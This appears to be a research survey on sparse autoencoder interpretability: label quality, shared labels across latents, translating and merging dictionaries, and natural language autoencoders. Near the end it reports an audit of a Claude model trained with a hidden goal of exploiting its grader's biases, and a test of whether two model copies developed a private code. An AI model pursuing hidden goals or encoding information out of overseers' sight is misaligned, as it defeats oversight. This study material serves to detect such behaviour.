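A more capable explainer didn't always write better descriptions. GPT-4.1-mini scored the descriptions from 0 to 100, and gave Llama 3.1 8B's descriptions of its own latents a 76. The larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 74 at best, and Qwen3-8B scored 70. The researchers think an explainer does better when its activations resemble those of the model it describes. For an explainer that works from vectors instead of texts, this similarity may matter more than size.

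### The same sentence in another language or script

A label can be accurate for the texts it was based on and still be too broad. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. Converting a sentence from one alphabet to the other changes neither its words nor its meaning, so a latent that tracks meaning should respond to both versions.

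The test used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Karne ran them through Gemma 3 27B and used SAEs from Gemma Scope 2 to record which latents fired at the last token of each sentence. Many latents seemed to follow meaning. On average, 39 per cent of the latents that fired on either an English sentence or its Russian paraphrase fired on both, compared with 13 per cent for unrelated sentences.

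Karne then selected latents that fired on both the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase and whose Neuronpedia labels described a meaning rather than the language or spelling. The table shows how often these latents failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
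| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the latents missed Serbian, averaged over its two alphabets, about four times as often as reworded English. One latent at layer 40 fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian but not in Cyrillic Serbian, a difference that its label, "Olympic athletes", gives no reason to expect.

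The comparison between languages has two weaknesses. Karne chose the latents because they fired on English and Russian, which gives those languages an advantage. Karne also looked only at the last token, and a translated sentence may end with a different word. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets has neither problem, so it is the most convincing part of the study. At layer 53, the latents missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin. Karne suggests that the model's training data contained less Serbian in Cyrillic than in Latin script.

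The choice of examples seems to be more at fault than the explainer. Labels from Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite gave almost the same ratio between the alphabets, and in a manual check, most labels fitted the texts on which their latents fired most strongly. The results also hardly changed when Karne included latents whose labels did not describe a meaning. So the latents respond unevenly to different forms of a sentence, and labels based on their strongest examples leave this out. Karne proposes showing explainers examples in several languages. That would not show whether the model has lost the meaning when a latent fails to fire, because a more general latent may fire instead.

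### What a high score shows

Real labels typically get higher detection scores than randomly assigned ones, so they contain information about their latents. But the higher scores don't show that the model learned anything corresponding to those latents.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. Labels for the resulting latents scored about as well as labels for latents from trained models. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar result using a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

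This result mainly makes a label's high score weaker evidence that the model learned the feature or uses it. The label can still be correct. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so an SAE can find a latent that fires on one word, and an explainer can describe it correctly. Such a latent is also easier to describe than one for an abstract idea, so a random network could match a trained one on the average score without having any latents for abstract ideas.

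Better tests for that question include checking whether a latent reappears in SAEs trained with other seeds, and removing the latent and measuring how the output changes. Few latents from the random GPT-2 reappeared across seeds.

One score from one small sample is weak evidence even of how well a label fits. Van der Ben and colleagues tested the scores' reliability, meaning that a repeated test gives a similar score, but not their validity, meaning that the score measures interpretability at all. They recommend repeating the test with new draws and treating the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the highest-scoring latents overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. They also want papers to report the corpus, the method of choosing examples, the number of draws and the explainer. Without this information, readers cannot tell whether one team's dictionary has a higher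 average score because of the texts that team used.

### Error or theory?

People can correct many of these faults without agreeing on what a feature is. They can replace the label for "rather than" after reading the passages, use more texts to get steadier scores, and add Cyrillic examples to find out what a latent misses. These are ordinary measurement problems, and explaining them doesn't require Feyerabend's argument about observation.

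More texts would give a better description of when the "John" neuron fires, but they wouldn't settle whether its label should describe those texts or the neuron's contribution to the next word, "John". That choice depends on whether one thinks a neuron is for detecting certain texts or for helping to produce the next word. The dependence is mild, though, because one label can state both facts, and people with either view can accept it.

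Theory has more influence on whether a list of texts seems to show one thing or several. On the superposition view, a neuron that fires on apparently unrelated texts is a mixture of features and needs several labels. Cammarata instead attributes most of the apparent mixing to a less worrying pattern, "recursive generalization". Both sides can accept the same record of when the neuron fired and still disagree about how many labels it needs. This is close to Feyerabend's distinction between an observer's trained response and the meaning of the sentence.

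Experiments on how the network uses a neuron, such as Cammarata's on the car feature, can still be relevant to the disagreement. Tigges and colleagues, who sorted neurons' uses into modes, describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for "tornado". A label written only from the neuron's strongest examples could easily omit tornadoes, and adding them wouldn't settle whether the neuron has two functions or one function with an exception.

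## Does the same label pick out the same feature?

The simplest way to translate between two dictionaries would be to match entries that have the same label, such as each team's latent for "plural nouns". This works only if few latents within a dictionary share a label, and if both teams would give matching latents the same label.

### One label, many latents

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, uses the term descriptive collision for cases in which several latents have the same label. If E(f) is the label of latent f, its collision cluster is

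C(f) = all latents g with E(g) = E(f)

and a collision occurs when the cluster has more than one member. Polysemanticity is the opposite problem, with several meanings for one latent. A label can be accurate for every latent in its cluster and still not tell a reader which of them it describes.

McCann measures in bits how far a label narrows the choice. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates, so picking out one latent among N takes log₂ N bits. If n latents share a label, someone who knows the label still needs log₂ n bits. On average, then, the labels supply

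I = log₂ N − sum over all labels of (n/N) log₂ n

Suppose a dictionary has four latents, labeled "commas", "dates", "plural nouns" and "plural nouns". Identifying one of the four takes 2 bits. The labels "commas" and "dates" each identify a single latent, but "plural nouns" fits two, and telling those two apart takes 1 more bit. Since this applies to half of the latents, the labels leave out 0.5 bits on average and provide 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits.

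McCann applied the measure to 722 latents that experts had labelled by hand, from SAEs for the small models Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Latents | 722 |
| Distinct labels | 235 |
| Latents that share their label with another | 593 (82.1%) |
| Latents with the commonest label, "plural nouns" | 101 |
| Bits needed to pick out one latent | 9.50 |
| Bits that the labels supply | 6.65 (70%) |
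| Bits still missing | 2.85 |

An average of 2.85 missing bits is equivalent to choosing among about seven (2^2.85) equally likely latents. But more than half of the 235 labels each belong to only one latent, while "plural nouns" leaves 101 candidates.

The counts contain a small error. McCann reports 470 latents from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, which add up to 747, and mentions only one duplicate. The missing 25 or so are too few to change the overall result.

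### Which latents the experts labelled

The labels come from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a project in which Marks, Rager and colleagues labelled latents that they found to affect a model's output on particular tasks. One of the main tasks was subject–verb agreement, so many of the latents respond to plural nouns. Thirteen of the fifteen most common labels are about singular or plural nouns, subjects or verbs, and they cover 307 of the 722 latents. A random sample from a dictionary would contain far fewer latents of this kind, and probably fewer collisions.

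The corpus also mixes two models and many layers. "Plural nouns" occurs at 18 sites, so knowing the site narrows the 101 candidates to five or six on average. A label may also recur across layers because a model can represent the same property in several of them. McCann accepts that such repetition may be harmless.

The corpus also has collisions within a single site, which matter more for translation. Ten latents at a single site share the label "she", and nine at a single site share the label "he".

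The experts' notes contained some of the missing detail. Notes on different "plural nouns" latents mention algebra, scientific text and multiple languages. The labels average only three words, and a dictionary published without the notes loses these distinctions.

McCann expects different features to share a label even more often when the labels are automatic, because explainers are given less evidence and tend to write general phrases. McCann did not test this, and exact duplicates could instead be rarer, since a language model may word the same idea in many ways. McCann's count also misses near-duplicates, because it includes only exact matches. It treats "promotes plural verbs", "promotes plural verb forms" and "predicts plural verbs" as three different labels, though few readers could say how they differ.

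Two papers give examples of this problem in automatic labels. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) lists five latents at layer 18 of one SAE whose descriptions all broadly refer to coffee, and asks how a user who wants to steer the model could choose among them by name. *SAGE* (2025) describes a latent in Qwen3-4B that Neuronpedia labelled as detecting English negative contractions with "n't". When the researchers tried new sentences, the latent fired on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't". If another dictionary had a latent that fired on all such contractions, the two latents would share a label despite detecting different things.

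### Why detection scores miss collisions

Suppose a dictionary has one latent for delayed trains and another for postponed sports matches, and an explainer labels both "delays". In a detection test of the train latent, the judge sees passages about delayed trains mixed with random passages on which the latent does not fire. Random passages seldom mention delays of any kind, so the judge classifies nearly every passage correctly. The label scores just as well for the sports latent, because neither test includes passages about other kinds of delay, which would show that the label is too broad.

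McCann also proves that two latents with the same label must get the same detection score if they fire on the same test texts, because the score depends only on the label and the record of firing. This condition is strict. If two latents fired on exactly the same texts everywhere, no test of firing could tell them apart. The trains and matches are a more worrying case, because those latents fire differently and their shared label doesn't reflect the difference.

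McCann's remedy, discrimination scoring, tests a label against the latent's nearest neighbours:

1. For latent f, find the k latents whose firing overlaps most with its own. The overlap is the number of texts on which both fire, divided by the number on which at least one fires (Jaccard similarity).
2. For each neighbour g, collect texts t⁺ on which f fires and g does not, and texts t⁻ on which g fires and f does not.
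3. Give a judge model the label of f and one text of each kind, and ask how likely f is to fire on each.
4. Count how often the judge gives t⁺ the higher probability. The score is this share, averaged over the neighbours.

A judge who knows only the label "delays" has no reason to choose a passage about a late train over one about a postponed match, so the score would be about 0.5. With the label "delayed trains", the score would be close to 1.

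However, the procedure might never compare these two latents. They rarely fire on the same texts, so their overlap is close to zero and neither would count as the other's neighbour. Choosing neighbours by decoder direction or by label similarity would probably catch more such pairs. McCann acknowledges that the score depends on how neighbours are chosen, and has not yet run the method on any dictionary. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the judge would have to make 32 comparisons per latent.

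McCann also suggests a correction that takes less work, which is to divide a label's detection score by the number of latents that share the label. A score of 0.9 for "plural nouns" would fall to about 0.009. An explainer could avoid the penalty by labeling one of the latents "nouns in the plural", which means the same thing.

### Reading two latents side by side

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a visual tool for comparing latents directly. Three interpretability researchers used it on an SAE with 16,384 latents for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. The tool first showed them pairs of latents with similar decoder directions (by default, a cosine of at least 0.40) and passages on which each latent fires. The researchers had to judge whether each pair divided a concept meaningfully or arbitrarily.

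One researcher found that latent 13143 fires on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state". Latent 13256 fires only on "state". Each latent's label was accurate, but the researcher noticed the odd division between them only after reading the two sets of passages together. This looks like feature absorption. Someone who translated another dictionary's "words beginning with 'sta'" as latent 13143 would miss every occurrence of "state".

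Arbitrary divisions seemed to be rare. Each researcher judged some pairs by hand and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest, giving totals of 57, 18 and 42 affected latents. The true number is probably higher. Kim and colleagues later made a reference set of 233 latents, spending more time on each and using a language model to help. Each researcher's earlier results included only 23 to 44 per cent of the arbitrary divisions in that set. The tool also leaves out pairs below the cosine threshold.

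For a single latent, the tool compares the labels from three explainers. It splits each label into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings, and scores the agreement from 0 to 1. If each explainer writes one phrase and all three phrases fall into one group, the score is 1. If only two of the phrases do, the score is 1/3.

The groups helped the researchers when passages were hard to interpret, but they could also mislead. One researcher read the groups before the passages and saw "missing" for latent 10361. Few passages seemed to fit, so the researcher judged the labels inadequate. The passages did express the idea, in phrases such as "citation omitted", and the researcher later reversed the decision. Agreement between explainers also doesn't rule out a collision, since all three could write "delays" for both the trains and the matches.

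Translation by label also needs each latent to have an accurate label. In the results, only 45 to 51 per cent of the latents fell in the well-explained category, and 43 to 46 per cent fell in a category for latents that fire on passages with no coherent pattern. These shares come mostly from the classifier, whose judgements agreed poorly with the reference set. If the shares are even roughly right, a large part of this dictionary has no useful label to match.

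### Four possible cases

Firing patterns provide a check on labels because software can compare the patterns without reading any words, for example with the firing similarity that Suvorikova and colleagues use. Two latents can share a label, a firing pattern, both or neither.

| Labels | Firing | Example | Result of translating by label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Two latents for "births" in Wikipedia category tags, from SAEs with different seeds | Correct match |
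| Same | Different | "Plural nouns" in algebra and "plural nouns" in multiple languages | False match |
| Different | Same | One latent with two labels, one about sections of academic papers and one about technical questions on forums | Missed match |
| Different | Different | The "sta" latent and the "state" latent | Correctly no match |

The two "births" latents come from Song and colleagues, who did not compare when they fire. But the explainer labelled each latent from the passages that activated it most strongly, and the labels are so specific that the latents very probably fire on much the same text.

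The latent with two labels is number 13746 in a Pythia-160M SAE. van der Ben and colleagues got the labels from different random draws of passages for this one latent, so the firing pattern is certain to be the same. Both labels had a detection score of 0.60, which gives no reason to prefer either. If another team's dictionary contained an exact copy of this latent, a search for the first label could miss it.

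Near-copies in different dictionaries could easily get different labels, because the explainer may be given different passages for each. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) compares released Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same layer that differ in size or sparsity. Among latents matched at a cosine above 0.70 (the median cosines were about 0.9), only 42.7 per cent in one comparison and 38.8 per cent in another fired most strongly on the same token as their match. Their overall firing patterns may still be similar, since two latents can fire on the same tokens but rank them differently. But an explainer given only the strongest examples would have partly different evidence for each latent.

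Even when a latent correctly has no single match in another dictionary, a combination of latents may still translate it. If another dictionary has one latent for all words beginning with "sta", that latent matches neither 13143 nor 13256, but the two together might translate it well.

### How close existing studies come

Song and colleagues compared labels with directions instead of firing patterns, using latents matched one to one between two of their TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M. GPT-4.1 labelled each latent from the ten passages where it fired most strongly, then rated the similarity of each pair's labels from 1 to 10. Each rating in the table is an average over 20 pairs.

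| Cosine of the decoder directions | Pairs in the range | Average similarity of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.71 |
| 0.11–0.19 | 311 | 2.19 |
| 0.19–0.34 | 975 | 3.27 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.28 |

Features from different runs therefore get similar labels when their directions are close. Some pairs with lower cosines also had similar labels. In one mid-range pair, both labels were about the word "yellow", and GPT-4.1 rated the match 9 out of 10. The conditions favoured agreement, because one team used one explainer and one body of text, and the same model both wrote and compared the labels.

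The study also measures only how often matched latents have the same label. Translating by label means using a label to find the matching latent, which is much harder. Suppose each of 16,384 latents has one true counterpart in the other dictionary, and the counterpart has the same label 80 per cent of the time. Suppose every other latent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having that label. A search for the label would then return the counterpart 80 per cent of the time, along with about 16 wrong latents on average, so fewer than one result in twenty would be right. In McCann's corpus, the chance that two latents share a label is roughly 3 per cent, though the choice of latents inflates that figure.

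Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether latents with the same name have the same effect, using SAEs for two image models. Li paired latents from different seeds by direction, removed each one from the model separately, and compared how the output changed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE.

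Li had also planned to test whether paired latents that pass have the same name. A latent was named after a type of object if at least half of its firing fell inside the outlines people had drawn of that object in the images. More than nine in ten latents got no name, so Li could not make the comparison as planned. Among the few pairs where both latents had names, the names matched in all 201 pairs that passed, but also in 29 of the 30 that failed. In this small sample, a shared name barely helped predict whether two latents had the same effect. The object categories were broad, and more specific names might predict this better.

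### A test for two teams' dictionaries

Nobody appears to have published a count of all four cases for dictionaries from different teams. The EleutherAI and Llama Scope dictionaries for layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B would be suitable, because both describe the same activations. A test could work like this:

1. Run the same new text through the model and record when every latent in both dictionaries fires.
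2. Label a sample of latents from each dictionary with one explainer, one prompt and one body of text. Keep the published labels for a separate comparison, since the teams used different explainers.
3. Draw some pairs because their labels are similar and others because their firing is similar. A purely random sample would be useless, since the dictionaries can form up to 34 billion pairs and nearly all of them differ in both respects.
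4. Ask judges who cannot see the firing data whether the two labels in each pair mean the same thing. Include pairs of labels for one and the same latent, to find out how much agreement is possible, and pairs of unrelated latents, to find out how much occurs by chance.
5. Sort the pairs into the four cases, using several cutoffs for firing similarity.

The test should report two rates separately. The first is the share of same-label pairs that also fire alike, which shows how far a user can trust a label match. The second is the share of pairs firing alike that also have the same label, which shows how many of those pairs a search by label would find. Collisions (different features with the same label) lower the first rate and unstable labelling lowers the second, so a single average could hide which problem is present.

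If latents are matched one-to-one, a latent that is split into several in the other dictionary would still count as a failure. For latents without a good match, the researchers could check whether a small group of latents in the other dictionary reproduces the firing pattern, and whether a reader could have found that group from its labels.

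## Can dictionaries be merged, or converted through a common one?

Two SAEs for the same site encode the same activations, so one encoding can be converted into the other even if no latent in one SAE has a counterpart in the other. The converter reconstructs the activation from dictionary A and then runs dictionary B's encoder on the result.

### Converting through the activation

Write h_A(x) for the strengths of A's latents on input x. The converted strengths are

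h_A→B(x) = ReLU(W_B (D_A h_A(x) + b_A) + c_B)

If B is a TopK or JumpReLU SAE, its own activation function replaces ReLU. B would compute ReLU(W_B a(x) + c_B) from the true activation a(x). The bracketed parts of the two formulas differ only by W_B(â_A(x) − a(x)), which is A's reconstruction error multiplied by B's encoder matrix. The conversion would be exact if A reconstructed every activation perfectly.

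Suppose dictionary A has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and dictionary B has one latent whose encoder row and decoder direction are both (0.6, 0.8). On the activation (3, 4), A's strengths are 3 and 4, and the converted strength is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, the same as B would compute directly. Now suppose A may use only one latent per token. It keeps the 4 and rebuilds the activation as (0, 4), so the converted strength drops to 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. If B's latent has a firing threshold of 4, it doesn't fire after the conversion, although it would fire on the original activation.

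Larger dictionaries usually reconstruct a model's activations with less error. For *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of eight sizes on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The mean squared error fell from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304, so a conversion out of the smallest dictionary starts with more than twice the error of a conversion out of the largest.

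The formula converts only numbers, not labels. If A's two latents are labeled "trains" and "delays" and B's is labeled "delayed trains", the result is 5, and shuffling the labels doesn't change it. The formula also doesn't give a fixed equivalent for any one latent, because whether B's latent fires depends on everything else active in A at that moment. Anyone who has the model could also get B's strengths by running B on the text. The conversion therefore shows that the two dictionaries describe the same thing, but a reader of A's labels can't use it to learn what B's labels mean.

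The formula doesn't work between dictionaries trained at different sites. Arditi's dictionaries for layers 11 and 19 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both describe lists of 4,096 numbers, so the arithmetic would still produce an answer. But the layer 19 dictionary's encoder was trained on activations that eight further layers had changed. Converting from layer 11 to layer 19 would require running those layers, and their attention components also need the activations of earlier tokens. The model has no layers that compute layer 11 activations from layer 19 activations.

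### Moving latents from one dictionary to another

Leask and colleagues tested whether the extra latents in a larger dictionary contain new information or only divide up what a smaller one already has. Their method, SAE stitching, inserts a latent from the larger SAE into the smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. The latent is novel if the error falls, but if the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice. They call this second kind a reconstruction latent, and it can replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

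Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by decoder direction. They counted a latent as novel if its highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 for GPT-2, or 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs. To make replacements, they linked every pair of latents above the cutoff and swapped each linked group as a whole. They moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288. Adding novel latents raised the number active per token, while swapping groups generally lowered it. Both steps reduced the error on average.

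The SAE with 1,536 latents has a latent for the phrase "make sure", but the nearest latents in the SAE with 768 have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Where that latent fires, the smaller SAE's error is 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere, while the larger SAE's error rises only from 2.23 to 2.52. Leask and colleagues found a similar pattern on average across 657 latents without a close counterpart, which make up over two-fifths of the larger dictionary. Translating into the smaller dictionary cannot recover information that it leaves out.

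The exact share of novel latents depends on the cutoff, which the researchers chose after looking at the data and set very differently for the two models. The result for "make sure" is more convincing because the researchers measured the missing information directly.

Some latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, for red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE might have nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, so that a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine, although they add no information. "Blue square" then translates into the small dictionary as "blue" plus "square", and "blue" translates into the large one as one of three latents, depending on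 the shape.

To find such combinations in a real dictionary, the team trained a meta-SAE, which rebuilds another SAE's decoder directions instead of a model's activations. The meta-SAE used about four of its 2,304 meta-latents to describe each decoder direction in a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. One for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

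These meta-latents explained 55.47 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. In a test on 1,000 latents, GPT-4o-mini used the descriptions of each latent's meta-latents to pick that latent's description from five options. It picked correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, but the four wrong options described random latents and so were probably easy to rule out.

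The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced them with the most similar ordinary directions and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. A small dictionary can thus be used to define the entries of a large one. These definitions are loose, since they miss nearly half of the variance. They also capture a latent's direction but not when it activates, so a passage about a famous German scientist might activate all the parts of "Einstein" without activating "Einstein" itself.

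Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. They recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

### Putting dictionaries together

Another option is to keep every entry of both dictionaries. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) proved in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* that averaging the reconstructions of several SAEs is the same as using one dictionary that contains all their latents, with each latent's strength divided by the number of SAEs. They call this naive bagging when the SAEs differ only in their seeds. In boosting, the first SAE rebuilds the activation, and each later SAE rebuilds the error that remains.

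The table compares ensembles of eight SAEs with a single SAE with as many latents as all eight combined. Stability is each latent's highest cosine similarity with any latent from the other training runs, averaged over all latents.

| | Explained variance, Pythia-160M | Stability, Pythia-160M | Explained variance, Gemma 2 2B | Stability, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large SAE | 0.987 | 0.204 | 0.948 | 0.268 |
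| Naive bagging | 0.929 | 0.731 | 0.974 | 0.633 |
| Boosting | 0.998 | 0.680 | 0.995 | 0.583 |

Eight small dictionaries together are thus much more reproducible than a single large one. But bagging produces many duplicates. If all eight SAEs have a latent for delays, each latent contributes an eighth of the signal, so removing one leaves seven-eighths in place.

Gadgil and colleagues saw the effect when they tried to remove gender from a classifier that predicts people's professions, trained on biographies of male professors and female nurses. They switched off the 20 latents most closely related to gender. On a scale where 0 means no improvement and 1 means the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data, the large SAE scored 0.047, bagging 0.021 and boosting 0.066. Boosting produces fewer duplicates, but none of the three methods removed much of the bias. The later SAEs in a boosted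 ensemble also reconstruct what the earlier ones missed, so they are not separate accounts of the activation.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs into one dictionary, dropping any latent whose direction had a cosine of 0.7 or more with that of a latent already in the pool. This avoided much of the duplication, and the pooled dictionary remained competitive with an ordinary TopK SAE on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. However, the rule would discard either the latent for delayed trains or the one for delayed flights as a copy, although the two never fire together.

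Combining dictionaries into a union doesn't translate between them, because the entries from each source keep their own labels. Turning the union into a single vocabulary requires a rule for deciding which entries are the same, which again means solving the matching problem.

### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can also train one dictionary on several sources, as they do with crosscoders, instead of joining finished dictionaries. They typically use crosscoders to compare a model with its fine-tuned version, such as Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Latents that only one version uses suggest what the fine-tuning changed.

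In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) used a four-step procedure to train one dictionary for four unrelated models with about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3.

1. Software cuts a text into stretches that end at a token boundary in all four models, since each model splits text into tokens differently. It records every model's activation at the end of each stretch.
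2. Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activation into strengths for the same list of latents.
3. The strengths are scaled so that no model dominates, then added up, and the latents with the highest totals become active in all four models. Half of the time, one randomly chosen model makes the selection alone.
4. Each model's decoder rebuilds its own activation from its own strengths, and also from each of the other models' strengths.

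The random choice in step 3 also lets the dictionary work later, when only one model is running. Used that way, it explained 80.3 per cent of the variance on average, compared with 83.1 per cent for SAEs trained separately for each model. A crosscoder trained for comparison explained 57.4 per cent, largely because it did very badly on Gemma. With joint selection, one model's feature strengths could be used to rebuild another model's activations, explaining about 75 per cent of the variance.

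Joint selection produces some of this agreement by forcing the models to use the same latents, so Ognev and colleagues also let each model select latents on its own. The strengths of a shared latent still correlated across models 1.8 times as well as those of latents matched between separate SAEs. A single label for each shared latent described it in all four models about as well as labels written for separate SAEs described theirs, but this comparison covered only latents whose labels had passed a clarity test.

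Kim, Mun and Han took a different route in *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026). They built a common space of 3,072 numbers that isn't sparse and has no labels. Each model m has an encoder E_m into this space and a decoder D_m out of it, so an activation a_m(x) from model m translates into model n's activations as

D_n(E_m(a_m(x)))

A new model needs only its own pair of adapters, and everything already connected to the space stays the same. Ten models need 20 adapters, compared with 90 converters if each model had to be converted directly to every other.

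The researchers then trained one TopK SAE on the common space, with 32,768 latents and 32 active at a time. When two models were given the same text, about 24 of each model's 32 active latents were the same (a Jaccard similarity of about 0.6). OLMo, which was added after the SAE was trained, did as well as the others.

Kim, Mun and Han trained their space to bring the models together, which explains some of this agreement. Separate training does not push two SAEs to agree, even on a single model. Nelson and colleagues point out that training the same SAE twice on the same model and data might yield different concepts and strengths. Separate training may therefore account for part of the disagreement between dictionaries.

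The method works only for compatible models. Before training, the team tested whether a simple linear map could pick out the matching text from 4,096 candidates. The map picked the right text at least 90 per cent of the time for models that passed the test, and at most 5 per cent of the time for those that failed.

For two dictionaries at one site of one model, a common space adds little, because the activation already serves as one. A shared dictionary would be a third dictionary, with its own seed and its own missed features. Shared training would be more useful between sites, where conversion by reconstruction fails. The layers of one model, which already share a tokenizer, could take the place of the four models. Each shared latent would then have one label and a direction at every layer. These two papers join different models and don't test this use. No adapter could recover from layer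 11 information that attention brings in only at layer 15.

### Training dictionaries to agree

There would be less to translate if repeated runs of the same method gave the same dictionary. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond SAEs* that runs differ because the encoder computes all the strengths in a single step. Their method, ConSDL, searches for the best strengths separately for each activation. Across four vision and language settings, it improved the consistency of directions between seeds by 17.6 per cent and that of strengths by 35.9 per cent, relative to the average of six SAE designs.

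*Aligned Training* (2026) describes a change that takes less compute. It requires the product of each latent's encoder row and decoder direction to equal 1, which leaves fewer ways to combine the two during training. In tests on Gemma 2 2B with about 65,000 latents, both ReLU and TopK SAEs learned more similar directions across seeds, starting early in training.

The largest improvement is in how often the most important latents reappear when an SAE is retrained from a different seed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines models in which a single direction accounts for at least 93 per cent of the variance in activations. In TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs for these models, the 50 most important latents reappeared across seeds less often than the rest of the dictionary, by 7 to 53 percentage points. SAEs with an L1 penalty did not have this problem. A gated SAE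 uses separate computations for whether a latent fires and how strongly it fires. On GPT-2, gated SAEs trained from different seeds shared only 11 per cent of their top 50 latents. Adding a penalty on the strengths raised this to 98 per cent, with slightly lower reconstruction error and about three more active latents per token.

The result qualifies the earlier finding that frequent latents reappear most reliably, since latents in some models can be both important and unstable. It also shows that a small technical factor can cause a large disagreement.

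None of these changes helps with dictionaries that teams have already published. They also only make runs of the same recipe agree, so two recipes could each become perfectly reproducible and still give different dictionaries. To get matching dictionaries, teams would have to adopt the same recipe, which would standardize the dictionaries rather than translate between them.

### English as the common language

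A natural language autoencoder (NLA) represents an activation as ordinary text instead of a list of latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic built NLAs for three Claude models (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Each NLA consists of two modified copies of the model it explains. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, estimates the original activation from that description alone.

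Without initial training, the verbalizer writes nonsense. The team first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize many passages of text, then trained both copies on pairs of summaries and activations. After this stage, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, with a penalty to keep its writing close to the earlier style. By the end of this training, the reconstructions explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

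The reconstruction goal doesn't require the text to mean what it appears to mean, so the two copies could have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

A description can also contain a concept that a dictionary has no entry for. The team had AI agents audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden goal was to exploit known biases in the system that had graded it during training. Agents with an NLA could discover this goal without access to the training data. An SAE trained on the same general text had latents for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of a biased grader. An NLA for a later layer didn't mention that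 idea either, though it did mention particular biases.

NLAs also produce false claims. Given a passage on Korean history, one named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Such claims were common, and further training did not make them rarer. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about details.

In principle, an NLA could connect two SAEs trained at the same site in the model. Someone could rebuild the activation from dictionary A, have the verbalizer describe it, and compare the text with B's labels. But the text loses 20 to 40 per cent of the variance, and it describes the whole activation rather than one latent. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) presents a tool better suited to translation. A fine-tuned language model receives a latent's decoder direction, with no example texts, and writes a label for it. An adapter lets the same model label directions from another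 model's SAE. Using one labeller for every dictionary would remove differences in labels caused by different explainers and example texts, but two different latents could still get the same label.

An NLA's vocabulary also comes partly from the instructions Claude was given for writing the first summaries. Claude had to list the four or five most important features for predicting the next word, and what the model must be "thinking about". The suggested categories included syntax, genre and narrative momentum. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases. The text is neutral between two SAEs because it doesn't rely on either one's list of latents, but using it means assuming that an activation consists of a few things that English can express.

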